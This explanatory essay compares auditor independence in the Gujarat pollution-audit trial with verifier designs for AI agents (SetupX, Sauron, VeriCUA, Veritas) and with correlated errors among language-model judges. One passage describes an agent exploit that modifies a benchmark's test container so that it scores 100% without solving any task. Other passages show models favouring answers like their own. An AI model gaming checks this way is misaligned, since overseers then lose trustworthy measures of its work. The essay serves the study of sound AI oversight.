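An auditor who gets evidence straight from its source can still misreport it, and has a reason to do so if the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. Financial auditing usually works this way, so there are few independently assigned audits to compare with the rest. The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that changed this arrangement for about half of the industrial plants involved.

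The experiment studied environmental audits, and measuring the dust in a chimney takes less judgment than deciding whether a customer will pay a $4 million debt. But the researchers chose at random which plants got a more independent auditor, so differences in the results should come from the arrangement rather than the kind of plant or auditor.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996, the Gujarat High Court introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant in the category covered by the experiment hired a private audit firm. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had safeguards similar to those in financial auditing. Teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm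 could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the certificate.

Judging by the prices, these safeguards seem to have done little. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants that disclosed a payment reported about 24,000 on average. Proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors must therefore have skipped some measurements. A firm that did so could undercut its competitors, and a reputation for leniency would bring it more clients.

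The board considered the reports unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2016), manufacturers complained that the programme was useless because the board never did anything with the results. In 2010 the High Court kept the programme and ordered the board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives".

### What changed for half of the plants

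The trial covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed an audit of this kind. The researchers left 240 in the ordinary system and moved 233 to a new one for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers chose an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
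3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

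The colleges were certified to audit only a more polluting class of plant, so they did not compete for these clients. They also took their own samples, whereas an engagement quality reviewer mostly reads the audit team's file.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges made surprise visits to some of the plants in the ordinary system. These visits did not affect any auditor's pay. They gave the researchers a second set of readings to compare with the auditors' reports in both groups.

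### False reports fell by four fifths

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants kept their chimney dust within the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor inventing a number would probably choose one in that range, because it is low enough to pass but not so low that it looks suspicious.

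The next table covers eight air and water pollutants and uses the trial's estimates. The last row shows how far the auditors overstated compliance.

| Readings within the legal limit | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system reduced the overstatement by 81%. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, so part of the 29-point difference may have arisen even if auditors reported honestly. But plants in the new system also knew the date, so advance warning cannot easily explain why the difference shrank.

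In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work in the two systems and found that the same firm reported a reading as compliant 18 percentage points less often in the new one, where the plant did not choose or pay the auditor and someone might repeat the measurements. Better auditors therefore don't explain the difference either.

The direction of the effect is unsurprising, as the title of a 2015 blog post about the trial, *Illustrating the obvious*, suggests, but its size and the failure of the older safeguards were hard to predict. The new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of dust readings just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% there.

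### Weaker evidence that pollution fell

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at as many plants as they could in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network all four researchers belong to, obscures this difference by reporting a 28% reduction in "air and water pollutants".

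The estimate also depends on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The effect on false reports is about six times its standard error, while the effect on pollution is about twice its standard error. The trial's evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore much stronger than its evidence that plants became cleaner.

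The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The board's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants more than ten times over, it did so in over 70% of cases.

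### Which part of the new system mattered?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If a central fund paid the fee but plants still chose their auditors, plants could keep looking for lenient ones. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. If no one rechecked the readings, auditors could keep the extra money from a higher fee without doing the work. The new fee made honest work affordable but not more profitable than inventing readings, since it was only 21,000 rupees above the usual price and taking real samples cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more per audit.

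Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay had an effect. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the ordinary system when accuracy pay began at the start of the second. Another change at that time could have contributed to the jump. The comparison also uses only the auditors' own readings, though the higher readings were probably more accurate, given how often auditors had reported too little pollution.

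The evidence that rechecks improve accuracy is more tentative. In the ordinary system, audit firms reported more accurately if the colleges had recently visited one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues suggest that these firms realised a recheck was possible even under that system.

A later study in Italy gives a better idea of what random assignment can do. Mayors chose their towns' auditors until a 2011 law introduced random selection. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, while the other provisions of the same austerity package took effect immediately. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns that had not. Random assignment broke the connections between auditors and mayors, and the towns' budget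 surpluses and debt repayments improved.

The result suggests that changing who chooses the auditor can help in financial auditing too, though towns did not switch at random and better budgets don't directly prove that audits became more truthful. Budgets improved more where auditors had been most at risk of serving the mayor, and where the new auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli sees a possible trade-off, since a random draw removes a biased choice but may send a town a less knowledgeable auditor. For company audits, where learning a client's books takes time, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year.

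Who chooses the checker also matters for setup tools. Developers who can choose the model or protocol that grades their tool could try several and publish the most favourable result. Zhou and colleagues designed both SetupX and the protocol that scored it. Nothing indicates that they tried other protocols first, but having a benchmark organiser assign the checker would remove the doubt.

### Later reforms and the missing rechecks

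Gujarat adopted much of the new system. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial, reports that in 2012 the board's leaders approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and that the board introduced them in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits which plant.

It is less clear what happened to the rechecks. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists only random assignment and the fixed fee as recommendations the board acted on, and J-PAL's description of the statewide system does not mention rechecks. Neither organisation gives figures for audit accuracy since 2015.

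On 29 August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random and leave fees to later guidelines. Another clause includes audits assigned by the company behind a project in an auditor's duties, which could let companies keep choosing their own auditors in some cases. Under the rules, a central agency must monitor auditors' performance, but no one is required to repeat a random sample of their measurements. In *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, the law students Adeel and Thakur propose that regulators review a random selection of audits.

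The national scheme is still at an early stage. The ministry put the National Productivity Council in charge of it on 18 March 2026, and the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* describes the application forms for auditors as "available soon".

### Why a clean report needs rechecking

A scheme without random rechecks might still investigate reports that reveal a problem, but it would miss most violations. For every 100 plants in the ordinary system, auditors reported dust readings above the limit at about 7, while the colleges found them at about 59. An inspector who visited only the 7 would miss at least 52 violations. Such visits would protect plants from false accusations, but would never reach plants falsely reported as within the limit.

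SetupX's Judge is in the same position as that inspector, because it tests only the Prosecutor's charges. In the Gujarat trial, the colleges randomly chose which readings to recheck, so a reading the auditor had reported as compliant was as likely to be rechecked as any other.

A 20% sample can be a strong deterrent. If the colleges pick visits independently, an auditor who invents the results of $k$ visits escapes every recheck with probability

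$$(1-0.2)^k$$

For ten visits, that is about 11%. A single mismatch is weak evidence because pollution varies from day to day, but readings that are repeatedly too low are hard to attribute to that variation.

For SetupX, suppose that someone investigates a random share $s$ of the approved setups from scratch, and that each investigation of a faulty setup finds the fault with probability $w$. The rate of false passes, which is $1-du$ with only the Prosecutor and the Judge, becomes

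$$P(\text{false pass}) = (1-du)(1-sw)$$

At the earlier illustrative rates, if a recheck has a 70% chance of finding each fault, rechecking a fifth of the approvals lowers the rate only from 24% to about 21%. Rechecking all of them would lower it to about 7%, but would take five times as many rechecks.

The sample had a larger effect in Gujarat because auditors knew about it and could change how they reported every reading. A Prosecutor that runs on a fixed model, with no memory of earlier results, would not adjust in this way, but its developers could change the prompt or train the model on the faults it missed.

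An operator can use random rechecks to estimate how many approvals are wrong, even if the rechecks don't deter anyone. If the operator rechecked 200 of 1,000 approved setups and found 20 faulty, it would estimate that 10% of approvals are faulty, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 15%. The true share could be higher, because the recheck may miss faults too.

The recheck also has to be a new investigation. The colleges measured the pollution again instead of checking the auditor's arithmetic. For a software project, the second checker should choose its own commands from the README, because rerunning the five the Prosecutor tried would probably miss the same broken command the Prosecutor missed.

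## Sauron and VeriCUA: two other ways to divide the work

SetupX's Judge cannot investigate a fault that the Prosecutor never charged. Two verifiers from October 2026 divide the work without that restriction. In Sauron, one agent investigates and proposes verdicts, and a separate check compares each of its claims with the source. In VeriCUA, the Judge chooses what to inspect, and a second agent, the Probe, inspects it.

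Sauron grades AI personal assistants, and VeriCUA grades agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Neither checks software installations, so their error rates don't apply to repository setup. But both research teams removed or replaced individual roles and measured the effect, which Zhou and colleagues did not do for the Prosecutor and the Judge.

### Sauron: every claim needs a source

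Sauron comes from the data company Scale AI and the University of Arizona. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* with the example of a user who asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a house-fund report. The assistant replies only that it has updated the report. The record behind that reply contains 51 events, and the rubric, or grading list, for the task has 30 criteria.

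The evidence for these criteria is in the final state and the trace. The final state is what the assistant left behind, such as saved files and values. The trace is the record of what the assistant did and what answers it received.

| Criterion | Source | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored house-fund goal is $20,000 | State | $20,000 | Met |
| The saved Amazon total matches the account data | State and trace | $1,147 in the report, $1,832.48 in the account data | Unmet |
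| The assistant consulted the Chase account before reporting the total | Trace | The lookup came first | Met |

To settle the first criterion, an agent called the investigator searches the state for the savings goal, reads the value and submits a claim that the stored goal is $20,000. It must include the type of evidence and the exact location, `budget.house_fund.goal`. A separate checker then looks up the value at that location. Because the claim is an exact value, ordinary program code can compare it with the stored one.

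Other claims need interpretation, such as the claim that the report attributes the overspending to one-off Amazon purchases. For these, the checker makes a fresh call to a language model with only the claim and the cited passage. The model doesn't see the investigator's reasoning, so a persuasive but mistaken argument can't influence it. If the source doesn't support the claim, or the checker can't find the source, the checker returns the claim to the investigator with a reason. In the example, it returns a claim that the assistant emailed the report.

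The investigator then proposes a verdict, and a finalizer accepts it only if claims that passed the check support it. A criterion about all items in a set needs evidence that covers the whole set. If the budget runs out, Sauron marks any undecided criterion as unmet and notes that evidence was missing.

SetupX has the opposite default and passes a setup that has no charges against it. In the earlier example of a README with 20 commands, one of them broken, a rubric could make each command a criterion. Sauron's investigator would then need evidence for all 20, and the criterion for any command it never tried would count as unmet.

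This wider coverage comes from the rubric. Sauron's checker is as limited as SetupX's Judge, because it tests only the claims it receives. If the rubric omitted the broken command, Sauron would miss it too.

### How often Sauron agrees with people

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 recorded episodes with 2,586 criteria. Two people graded every criterion independently, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. About 30% of the criteria were unmet, so a verifier that approved everything would be right 70% of the time without finding a single failure. The main measure is therefore F1, a score that gives no credit for correct approvals. If a verifier finds $h$ failures, raises $a$ false alarms and lets $b$ failures pass, its score is

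$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + a + b}$$

Running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found about 755 failures, missed 21 and raised 44 false alarms. This gives it an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 means no errors and 0 means no failures found. The best rival, an agent called Gandalf that inspects the final state but not the trace, scored 0.92, with 43 missed failures and 78 false alarms. Gandalf gave 121 wrong verdicts in total, compared with Sauron's 65. Sauron also cost 23% less and scored higher than Gandalf with all eight language models in the test, by between 0.01 and 0.05.

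The two human graders initially disagreed on about 5% of the criteria, or roughly 130, which is more than either system got wrong. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 of Sauron's disagreements with the final labels, and all but three were about how to read the criterion. One criterion asked for a billing date of May 22, 2026, and Sauron rejected a report that gave only "May 22". Checking sources more carefully won't prevent that kind of error. The `awx` crash poses the same problem for SetupX.

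In a second test, Sanayei and colleagues planted 13 kinds of fault in other recorded episodes to make 637 pairs, each with a faulty version and a clean one. In some they deleted a lookup from the trace, and in others they added a claim about something the assistant had never done. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions.

Gandalf detected 52% of the faults with a 43% false alarm rate, but many of the faults were visible only in the trace, which it could not see. With the full trace, it detected 74% with 7% false alarms. Autorubric, a simpler judge that also got the trace but could not inspect the state, detected 84% with 13% false alarms. The trace therefore explains much of Sauron's lead. The rest came largely from cases where the trace and state conflict, for example when a tool reports that it saved a value but the value is missing. Sauron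 judged every such pair correctly, while Gandalf, even with the trace, flagged the clean versions more often than the faulty ones.

The 97% is a poor guide to how well Sauron would catch faults that nobody planted, because Sanayei and colleagues chose the faults themselves and built Sauron to compare trace with state. They also ran it on TRAIL, a set of 148 recorded agent runs in which other researchers had marked the real errors. On the larger part of that set, Sauron's F1, averaged over 21 categories of error, was 0.53, compared with 0.46 for each of two rivals. Nobody has trained an assistant to get past Sauron, which would be a harder test than either of these.

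### What Sauron loses without each part

The ablations cover 860 verdicts, again with GPT-5.6 Sol. The costs are relative to the complete system.

| Version of Sauron | Change in F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.96 (baseline) | 1.00 |
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole trace in the prompt instead of searches | +0.01 | 3.03 |
| No introductory briefing on the task | 0.00 | 1.15 |
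| No model check of claims that need interpretation | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| Model check for exact claims too, instead of program code | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| No claim checking | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Separate investigation for each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63 |

An F1 score of 0.96 works out to about 8 wrong verdicts for every 100 failures found. The figure rises to about 15 without claim checking and about 47 without the trace. Separate claim checking therefore prevents nearly half of the errors that would otherwise occur, and access to the trace prevents far more.

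The loss from removing the trace would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Of the 860 verdicts, 354 came from the test with planted faults, where the trace is often the only evidence. In the 100 ordinary episodes, only 16% of the criteria concerned the assistant's actions rather than the results. Even on those criteria, Gandalf scored 0.90 without the trace, because many actions also leave evidence in the final state.

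The 0.03 loss from removing claim checking may understate the value of separating the roles. In that version, the investigator still had to cite a source that existed, and the finalizer still reviewed every verdict, so the loss reflects only the value of comparing the claim with the cited text. No version let the investigator decide alone, so the full value of dividing the roles remains unmeasured. The investigator and the checker also ran on the same model, and a checker running on a different model might have caught other mistakes.

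Claim checking accounts for 40% of Sauron's cost, or about $120 of the $298 spent grading the 100 episodes. If it prevents errors at the same rate as in the ablation, it avoids about 45 wrong verdicts on those episodes, at roughly $2.60 each. That is cheap if a wrong verdict makes a developer look for a fault that doesn't exist. An operator who needs to save money could keep the check and use a smaller model. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the complete system scored 0.94 on the 100 episodes and cost $64.

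### VeriCUA: a Judge that directs the search

Developers often train computer-using agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for each task they complete. This requires checking whether a task is complete, which screenshots may not show. For example, a document can look finished even though the agent never saved it. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses two agents to check whether a task is complete.

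The Judge reads the task, the list of actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is success if every check is satisfied and failure if any check is violated. Otherwise, the Judge can send the unresolved checks to the Probe. The Probe opens menus and files on the live computer for up to 15 steps, then returns its assessment with screenshots. The Judge then updates its checks and may use the Probe once more.

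The Probe's success depends heavily on what the Judge requests. In one task, every slide of a presentation needed speaker's notes. GPT-5.4, acting as Judge with only written instructions, requested a slide-by-slide comparison, and the Probe kept scrolling without reaching a conclusion. The trained Judge requested a slide with missing notes, and finding one was enough to show that the task was incomplete. In another task, the agent was supposed to disable a setting. The Probe reached the relevant menu in two steps when the check named it, but searched unsuccessfully for nine steps when the check named only the setting.

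### What training changed

Wang and colleagues first trained the Judge on about 1,270 examples from a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, keeping only those with correct verdicts. They then let it practise on finished tasks and rewarded it according to the result:

| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Undecided or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

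They left the Probe unchanged throughout, so that any improvement had to come from the Judge.

The rewards determine how sure the Judge should be before it stops. Let $x$ be its chance of being right from the screenshots alone and $y$ its chance after using the Probe. If it always reaches a verdict, the expected rewards are $1.7x - 0.7$ and $y - 0.3$, so using the Probe pays when

$$y > 1.7x - 0.4$$

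Once $x$ exceeds about 82%, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so even a Probe that guaranteed the right answer would not be worth using. A Judge that follows these incentives will accept an almost one-in-five chance, by its own estimate, of being wrong. That can make sense in training, when a developer needs thousands of inexpensive verdicts, but it would be a strange rule for an auditor. Wang and colleagues later used the trained Judge to supply rewards for another agent, and the Judge tried to call the Probe on only about 4% of runs.

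The main comparison measured how often each Judge's verdict matched the benchmark's programmed test, on 414 desktop runs and 100 runs each on phones and the web. All the Judges could use a Probe.

| Judge | Desktop (OSWorld) | Phone (MobileWorld) | Web (WebArena-Verified) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, instructions only | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% |
| Kimi-K2.6, instructions only | 75.85% | 74.00% | 59.00% | 69.62% |
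| Qwen, 4 billion parameters, instructions only | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| Same Qwen model, trained | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |
| MiniCPM, 1 billion parameters, instructions only | 52.29% | 58.75% | 40.50% | 50.51% |
| Same MiniCPM model, trained | 77.11% | 75.50% | 62.25% | 71.62% |

The stronger Judges given only instructions averaged between 68% and 70%, despite large differences in size. Adding examples to their instructions changed their averages by at most about one point. A small model averaged 74.08% after training. Wang and colleagues conclude that knowing what to check matters more than model size.

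The small trained model's average advantage over GPT-5.4 comes mainly from the phone tasks, where the gap of 13.5 points is too large to be explained by the small sample. The gap of about four points on web tasks could easily be chance, and on desktop tasks GPT-5.4 did as well without training as the small model did with it. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may also need less training.

The Probe clearly helps the trained Judge, whose verdicts matched the programmed test on 74.09% of desktop runs with no Probe rounds and 82.00% with up to two. Most of the gain came from the first round. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, because an "uncertain" verdict matches neither success nor failure. If the Judge had to guess without a Probe, it would get some of those cases right.

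The Probe's size hardly affected agreement. When Wang and colleagues replaced the standard 35-billion-parameter model with 9-billion and 4-billion versions, agreement stayed between 82.00% and 82.73%. Finding a menu is evidently easy once someone has named it. They tested this only on desktop tasks and within one family of models, so a Probe that had to diagnose a failed compilation might need to be more capable.

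### Choosing the evidence and checking it

The three systems place the separation at different points in the work:

| | SetupX | Sauron | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to examine | Prosecutor | Author of the rubric, then the investigator | Judge |
| Who collects the evidence | Prosecutor | Investigator | Probe |
| Who checks the evidence again | Judge | Separate checker | Usually nobody |
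| Result if the evidence settles nothing | Pass | Unmet | No reward |

Unlike SetupX's Judge, VeriCUA's Judge can ask for more checks, much as an engagement partner can during an audit. Suppose a Prosecutor reported that awxkit imports correctly and filed no charge. A Judge with VeriCUA's powers could ask someone to start `awx`, which would reveal the crash.

But the Judge does little to test the answers it gets. Wang and colleagues instruct it to treat the Probe's assessment "as your default baseline" and to overrule it only if a screenshot clearly contradicts it. The Judge sees only the screenshots that the Probe selected, not the rest of the search. SetupX's Judge, by contrast, runs its own commands on every charge.

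A setup verifier could combine the two powers by letting the Judge request further tests and repeat some of them. The Judge would then be partly responsible for the investigation and might become biased toward the tests it chose, as an engagement partner can. Random rechecks like those in Gujarat could offset that bias.

### When a fixed rule gives the verdict

Some designers don't let language models make the final decision. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) assign six roles to models, which break an agent's work into claims, propose tests, run them and review the results. A conventional program then computes the verdict. The work fails if any required condition is conclusively refuted, and it gets a full pass only if there is conclusive evidence for every condition. If a necessary test is impossible, the program reports a partial result. The model that lists the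 conditions sees the task but not the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't persuade it that passing the supplied tests is enough.

Sun, Chen and colleagues had their system pick the best of five attempts at each of 36 computing tasks. It succeeded on 30, against 24 for a verifier that used the same model to score the written record. The comparison favours the new system, because only it could inspect a reconstruction of the finished work. It also got credit whenever a correct attempt was among those tied for first, and grading with a few verdict grades produces more ties than a fine-grained score.

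The fixed rule did not prevent false passes. One task asked for the fifth most similar document in a list, and the agent ranked the documents wrongly. The verifying models checked the answer against the agent's own ranking, and because the two matched, the program reported a full pass. Satyam's auditors made the same mistake with the forged bank replies. A stronger model avoided the error in the ranking task, but it still approved a faulty database recovery based on the database that the agent had repaired.

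A rule can also require stronger evidence for one verdict than for another. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule to computer-using agents. This system, developed at Google and the University of Hong Kong, is different from the other one named VeriCUA. On a live machine, one reading of a saved file or database can confirm a requirement, but rejecting it takes two separate refutations. The agent's own statement that it finished never counts as confirmation. If the evidence neither confirms nor rejects the requirement, the system abstains.

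It approved between 5% and 14% of failed runs in three environments, while two rivals approved between 15% and 28%. It also abstained on 18% to 30% of runs, and Sun, Yu and colleagues count an abstention as a rejection, which in itself lowers the number of false passes. Being able to abstain would still be valuable for SetupX's Judge, which lacks that option. For recorded runs, where no live machine is available, the Google system often falls back on a model's first impression, as it did for 23% of the web tasks. A rule-based system may therefore still leave a good share of its verdicts to a model.

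In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the checking program before anyone has attempted the task, so no attempt can influence it. The instructions give the final state priority over the agent's record, because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it. When such programs erred, they mostly rejected correct work. *VReAct* (2026) notes that all fixed checks give the same answer every time but miss any fault their rules don't describe.

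### How much depends on access

Several of these results support Sauron's ablation, in which access to evidence mattered more than a second check. The Google system provides the clearest support because only its access changed. When it could inspect Android phones only through the screen, it reached a decision on 45% of runs and recognised 58% of the successful ones. When it could also read files and databases, it reached a decision on 82% of runs and recognised 88% of the successful ones. It wrongly approved three runs in each version.

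*OpenComputer* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a programmed verifier that reads an application's exact state. It matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model acting as judge matched them on 95. If an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, the screen looks almost right, but a program that reads the cells will detect the error. Because the program and the model also had different access to the application's state, the comparison doesn't show how well a model would judge from the same readings.

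Access can also expose the checker to tampering. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known programming benchmarks without solving a single task. The benchmarks ran the official tests in a container that the agent could modify and accepted the output without verifying it.

Zhou and colleagues could measure the effects of access and separation directly for SetupX. They judged the same containers four times, with and without the record of the setup agent's actions and with and without the Judge, and compared each set of verdicts with human labels.

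## Do two models miss the same faults?

A second checker that does its own search can find faults the first one missed, unless the two tend to miss the same ones. SetupX's Prosecutor and Judge run on the same language model, so they may miss the same faults. Researchers have measured how often separate checkers fail together, first with human programmers and more recently with language models.

### The formula for shared misses

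Error correlation, written $\rho$, measures how far two checkers tend to be wrong on the same cases, beyond what their separate error rates imply. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. If each checker misses a share $m$ of the faults, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

The term $m^2$ is the overlap that independent checkers would have by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlation. For two checkers that each miss 20% of faults, the formula gives:

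| Error correlation | Faults that both miss | Chance that the second checker also misses a fault the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 68% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

Two checkers that have nothing in common can still tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose 80% of faults are easy and each checker misses 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each checker misses 80% of those. Each checker then misses 20% of faults overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, the two checkers miss the same 13% of all faults, a correlation of about 0.56.

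The formula applies only if both checkers search for faults. SetupX's Judge only tests the Prosecutor's charges, so if the Prosecutor misses 20% of faulty setups, at least 20% of them will pass, whichever model is the Judge. Reducing that figure requires a second Prosecutor or a fresh investigation like the rechecks in Gujarat.

Correlation does proportionally more damage when the checkers are good. If each checker misses 20% of faults, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the share that both miss. If each misses 0.1%, the same correlation multiplies that share by about 250.

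### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers faced this problem with critical software long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the versions vote on each result. The method relies on the assumption that the versions will fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson reported a large test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

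Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

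Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Versions written by students in different locations still failed on the same cases. One version from Irvine failed on 97 cases, and two versions from Virginia each failed on 94 of those. The correlation between failures was about 0.53 for one of these Irvine-Virginia pairs.

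About half of the faults involved at least two programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer, testing whether three points lie on a line, checked for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' grasp of geometry and numerical analysis rather than to the specification, which they had already corrected using lessons from an earlier experiment.

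The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described their work inaccurately. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but they thought a system with more versions might still be reliable enough if its designers allowed for shared failures in their calculations.

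### Language models choose the same wrong answers

Language models learn from overlapping text and often by similar methods, so their shared mistakes have more possible causes than the students' did. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the public leaderboard Helm. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

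These percentages describe whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, whereas a checker that approves a faulty setup can be wrong in only one way. They therefore can't be used as values of $\rho$ in the formula. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options would mislead anyone. Still, the gap is far too large to attribute to chance.

The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers. On Helm, a shared developer added about 2 percentage points to the rate of matching errors, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5. On the leaderboard with 349 models, a shared developer added about 7 points and the same increase in accuracy added only about 1.

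*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. To test how this affects grading, the researchers had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

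A bias like this could make SetupX's Prosecutor too lenient with setups produced by its own model. It could have raised the pass rates of all eight systems in the main comparison, but because they all ran on that model, it probably did not favour SetupX over the other systems.

Hiding who produced the work does not solve the problem. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images, each time in a new session and without knowing which of the six had written the answer. Models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than another model's, even after adjusting for lenient verifiers and for errors that are easy to accept.

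However, removing the conversation can help with some errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Tsui of 14 open models, in which models missed 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. A fresh session should help with errors like these, which the model can recognize, but it cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

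### Does another developer's model help?

A designer might expect a model from another company to have different blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with judges that choose the better of two answers. They also converted each group's average correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For $n$ judges, this is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

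All the groups in the next table judged the same 400 pairs of answers.

| Group of judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, each with two prompts | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

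The three frontier models from different companies all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across all six frontier models, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. Between a frontier model and an open-weight one, it was 0.07. So a difference in capability reduced the correlation far more than a difference in developer did.

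Changing the prompt did not consistently help either. Each open-weight model judged with two prompts, one asking it to choose an answer directly and one asking it to rate each answer. Judges from the same model family erred together slightly less often than judges from different families on one dataset, and clearly more often on another. The Prosecutor's and Judge's prompts differ more than these two did because they assign different tasks, but that alone does not guarantee different mistakes.

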